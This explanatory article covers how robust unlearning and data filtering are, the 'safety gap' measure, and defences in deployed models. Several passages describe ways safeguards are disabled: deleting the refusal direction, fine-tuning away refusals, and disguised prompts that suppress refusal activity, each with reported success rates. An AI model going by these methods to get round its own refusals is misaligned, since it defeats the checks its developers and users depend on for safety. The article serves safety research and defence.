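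Suppose a model has unlearned the birthdays of 100 people. Retraining it on 80 of them gives it no information about the other 20, so if it can then state those too, they must still have been in its weights. When Deeb and Roger tested unlearning methods this way, retraining recovered 88% of the original accuracy on facts from pretraining, so the methods had mostly made the information harder to reach.

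A new network trained to imitate an unlearned model gives the same answers but relearns the missing ability much more slowly than that model does, as described in the discussion of fine-tuning. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* turns this into a method. The researchers copy the unlearned model, partly overwrite the copy's weights with random noise, and train the copy to imitate the original. The noise damages everything, including the hidden ability, and the training then restores only what is visible in the original's answers.

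Adding more noise removes the hidden ability more thoroughly, but repairing the model then takes more computation. In experiments on arithmetic and language, the method's strongest setting produced models as robust as those trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much computation. The method also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, which is useful in practice because developers may not know in advance which texts to filter.

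### Facts are easier to leave out than skills

Filtering works best when an ability depends on specific information that a model can't infer and rarely needs for anything else. Details about handling a particular pathogen may qualify. Filtering is less suited to preventing a model from breaking into computers, because that mostly draws on programming, debugging and knowledge of how networks operate, all of which a model also needs to write and repair ordinary software.

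The Chinese company Moonshot tried this kind of filtering on its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), removing material about cyberattacks from the training data lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor scored 33%, so filtering reduced the gain between the two models by about a sixth, from 57.5 to 48 percentage points. On those figures, the other changes between the models affected the score far more than the filtering did.

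A developer could filter more aggressively, but removing enough text about software to make a model bad at hacking would probably make it bad at programming too. Proud and Fram's model may have relearned Perl quickly for a related reason, since a model that knows several other programming languages has little left to learn.

Developers therefore have to rely mainly on controlling how a model uses its general skills. For some kinds of dangerous knowledge, they can choose whether to rely on such control, and that choice matters most when they plan to publish the weights.

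### Measuring what refusal holds back

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, propose a way to estimate how much a model's safety depends on suppression. They define a model's effective dangerous capability as

accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects × rate of compliance with dangerous requests

and the safety gap as the increase in this product when they disable the model's safeguards. The accuracy comes from multiple-choice questions that are mostly harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The compliance rate comes from open-ended requests for help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks.

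If a model answers 85% of the questions correctly and complies with 5% of the requests, its effective capability is 0.85 × 0.05, or about 0.04. If removing the safeguards raises compliance to 95%, effective capability rises to about 0.81, for a safety gap of 0.77. Refusal training lowers only the compliance rate, which an attacker with the weights can raise again, while filtering and successful unlearning lower the accuracy, which is harder to restore.

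The real results for Llama 3 models on biology are similar to this example. Accuracy rose from about 55% in the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% in the 405-billion-parameter model, and disabling the safeguards hardly affected it. Most of the intact models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while some of the modified ones complied with as many as 95%. As size increased, the effective capability of the intact models stayed roughly constant, but the safety gap grew. From tests of the intact models alone, the largest would therefore have seemed about as safe to publish as the smallest.

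The product is a rough measure. A model that knew nothing about biology would still get a quarter of the four-option questions right by guessing, so it would score 0.25 if it complied with every request. Guessing also makes the growth look smaller than it is, because after correcting for guessing, an accuracy of 85% represents twice as much knowledge as 55% does. Choosing the right option is also much easier than writing a workable plan. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure could overestimate the danger if a model is worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones.

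Some ways of disabling safeguards also damage the model. Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Deleting the refusal direction caused almost no such loss. The gap grew with model size in the only two model families tested, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and neither had defenses designed to resist tampering.

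### When users can't change the weights

Many people use models only through a website or an app, so they can't carry out most attacks on weights and activations, such as pruning a neuron or deleting a direction. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that a company that keeps its weights private can also filter requests and answers, monitor the model as it runs, and cut off users who abuse it. Once the weights are public, users can run the model without any of these protections.

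Suppression can be enough in such a setting, because refusal doesn't have to stop every harmful answer by itself. If refusal fails on 2% of attempts, a separate filter misses 5% of harmful answers, and the two fail independently, only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. In practice the same disguise may get past both, so more attempts will succeed than that, but there should still be fewer than with refusal alone.

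However, a user can sometimes shift the model's internal balance through the prompt alone. Coalson and Hong tested six ways of disguising a request, and all of them reduced the model's activity along the refusal direction, by as much as 83%. They also tested whether this reduction caused harmful answers in a Gemma model trained with another defense. One kind of disguise produced harmful answers 82% of the time. Restoring the refusal direction while the model answered reduced this to zero, whereas adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%. Relying on one direction for refusal can therefore make a model vulnerable even when its weights are private.

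Redundancy should help here too, and the results for ABS-Align suggest that it does. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko didn't train their models on disguised requests, but the average success rate across ten kinds of disguise still fell from 42–69% to 13–33%, depending on the model.

Prompts designed to get past refusal can also be fragile. Peng and colleagues tested such prompts, which others had written, on slightly noisy copies of the models. The prompts became much less effective, although the noise was too weak to disturb ordinary refusals. In this case, the harmful answer depended on a fine balance. A company could defend its model by adding a little noise before each answer, but Peng and colleagues note that attackers could respond by designing prompts that work on many noisy copies at once.

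Keeping the weights private also doesn't always stop users from changing them. Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Insiders or thieves might also obtain the weights. A company that offers fine-tuning can inspect the training data and test the new model before anyone uses it, but it can't do either after a theft.
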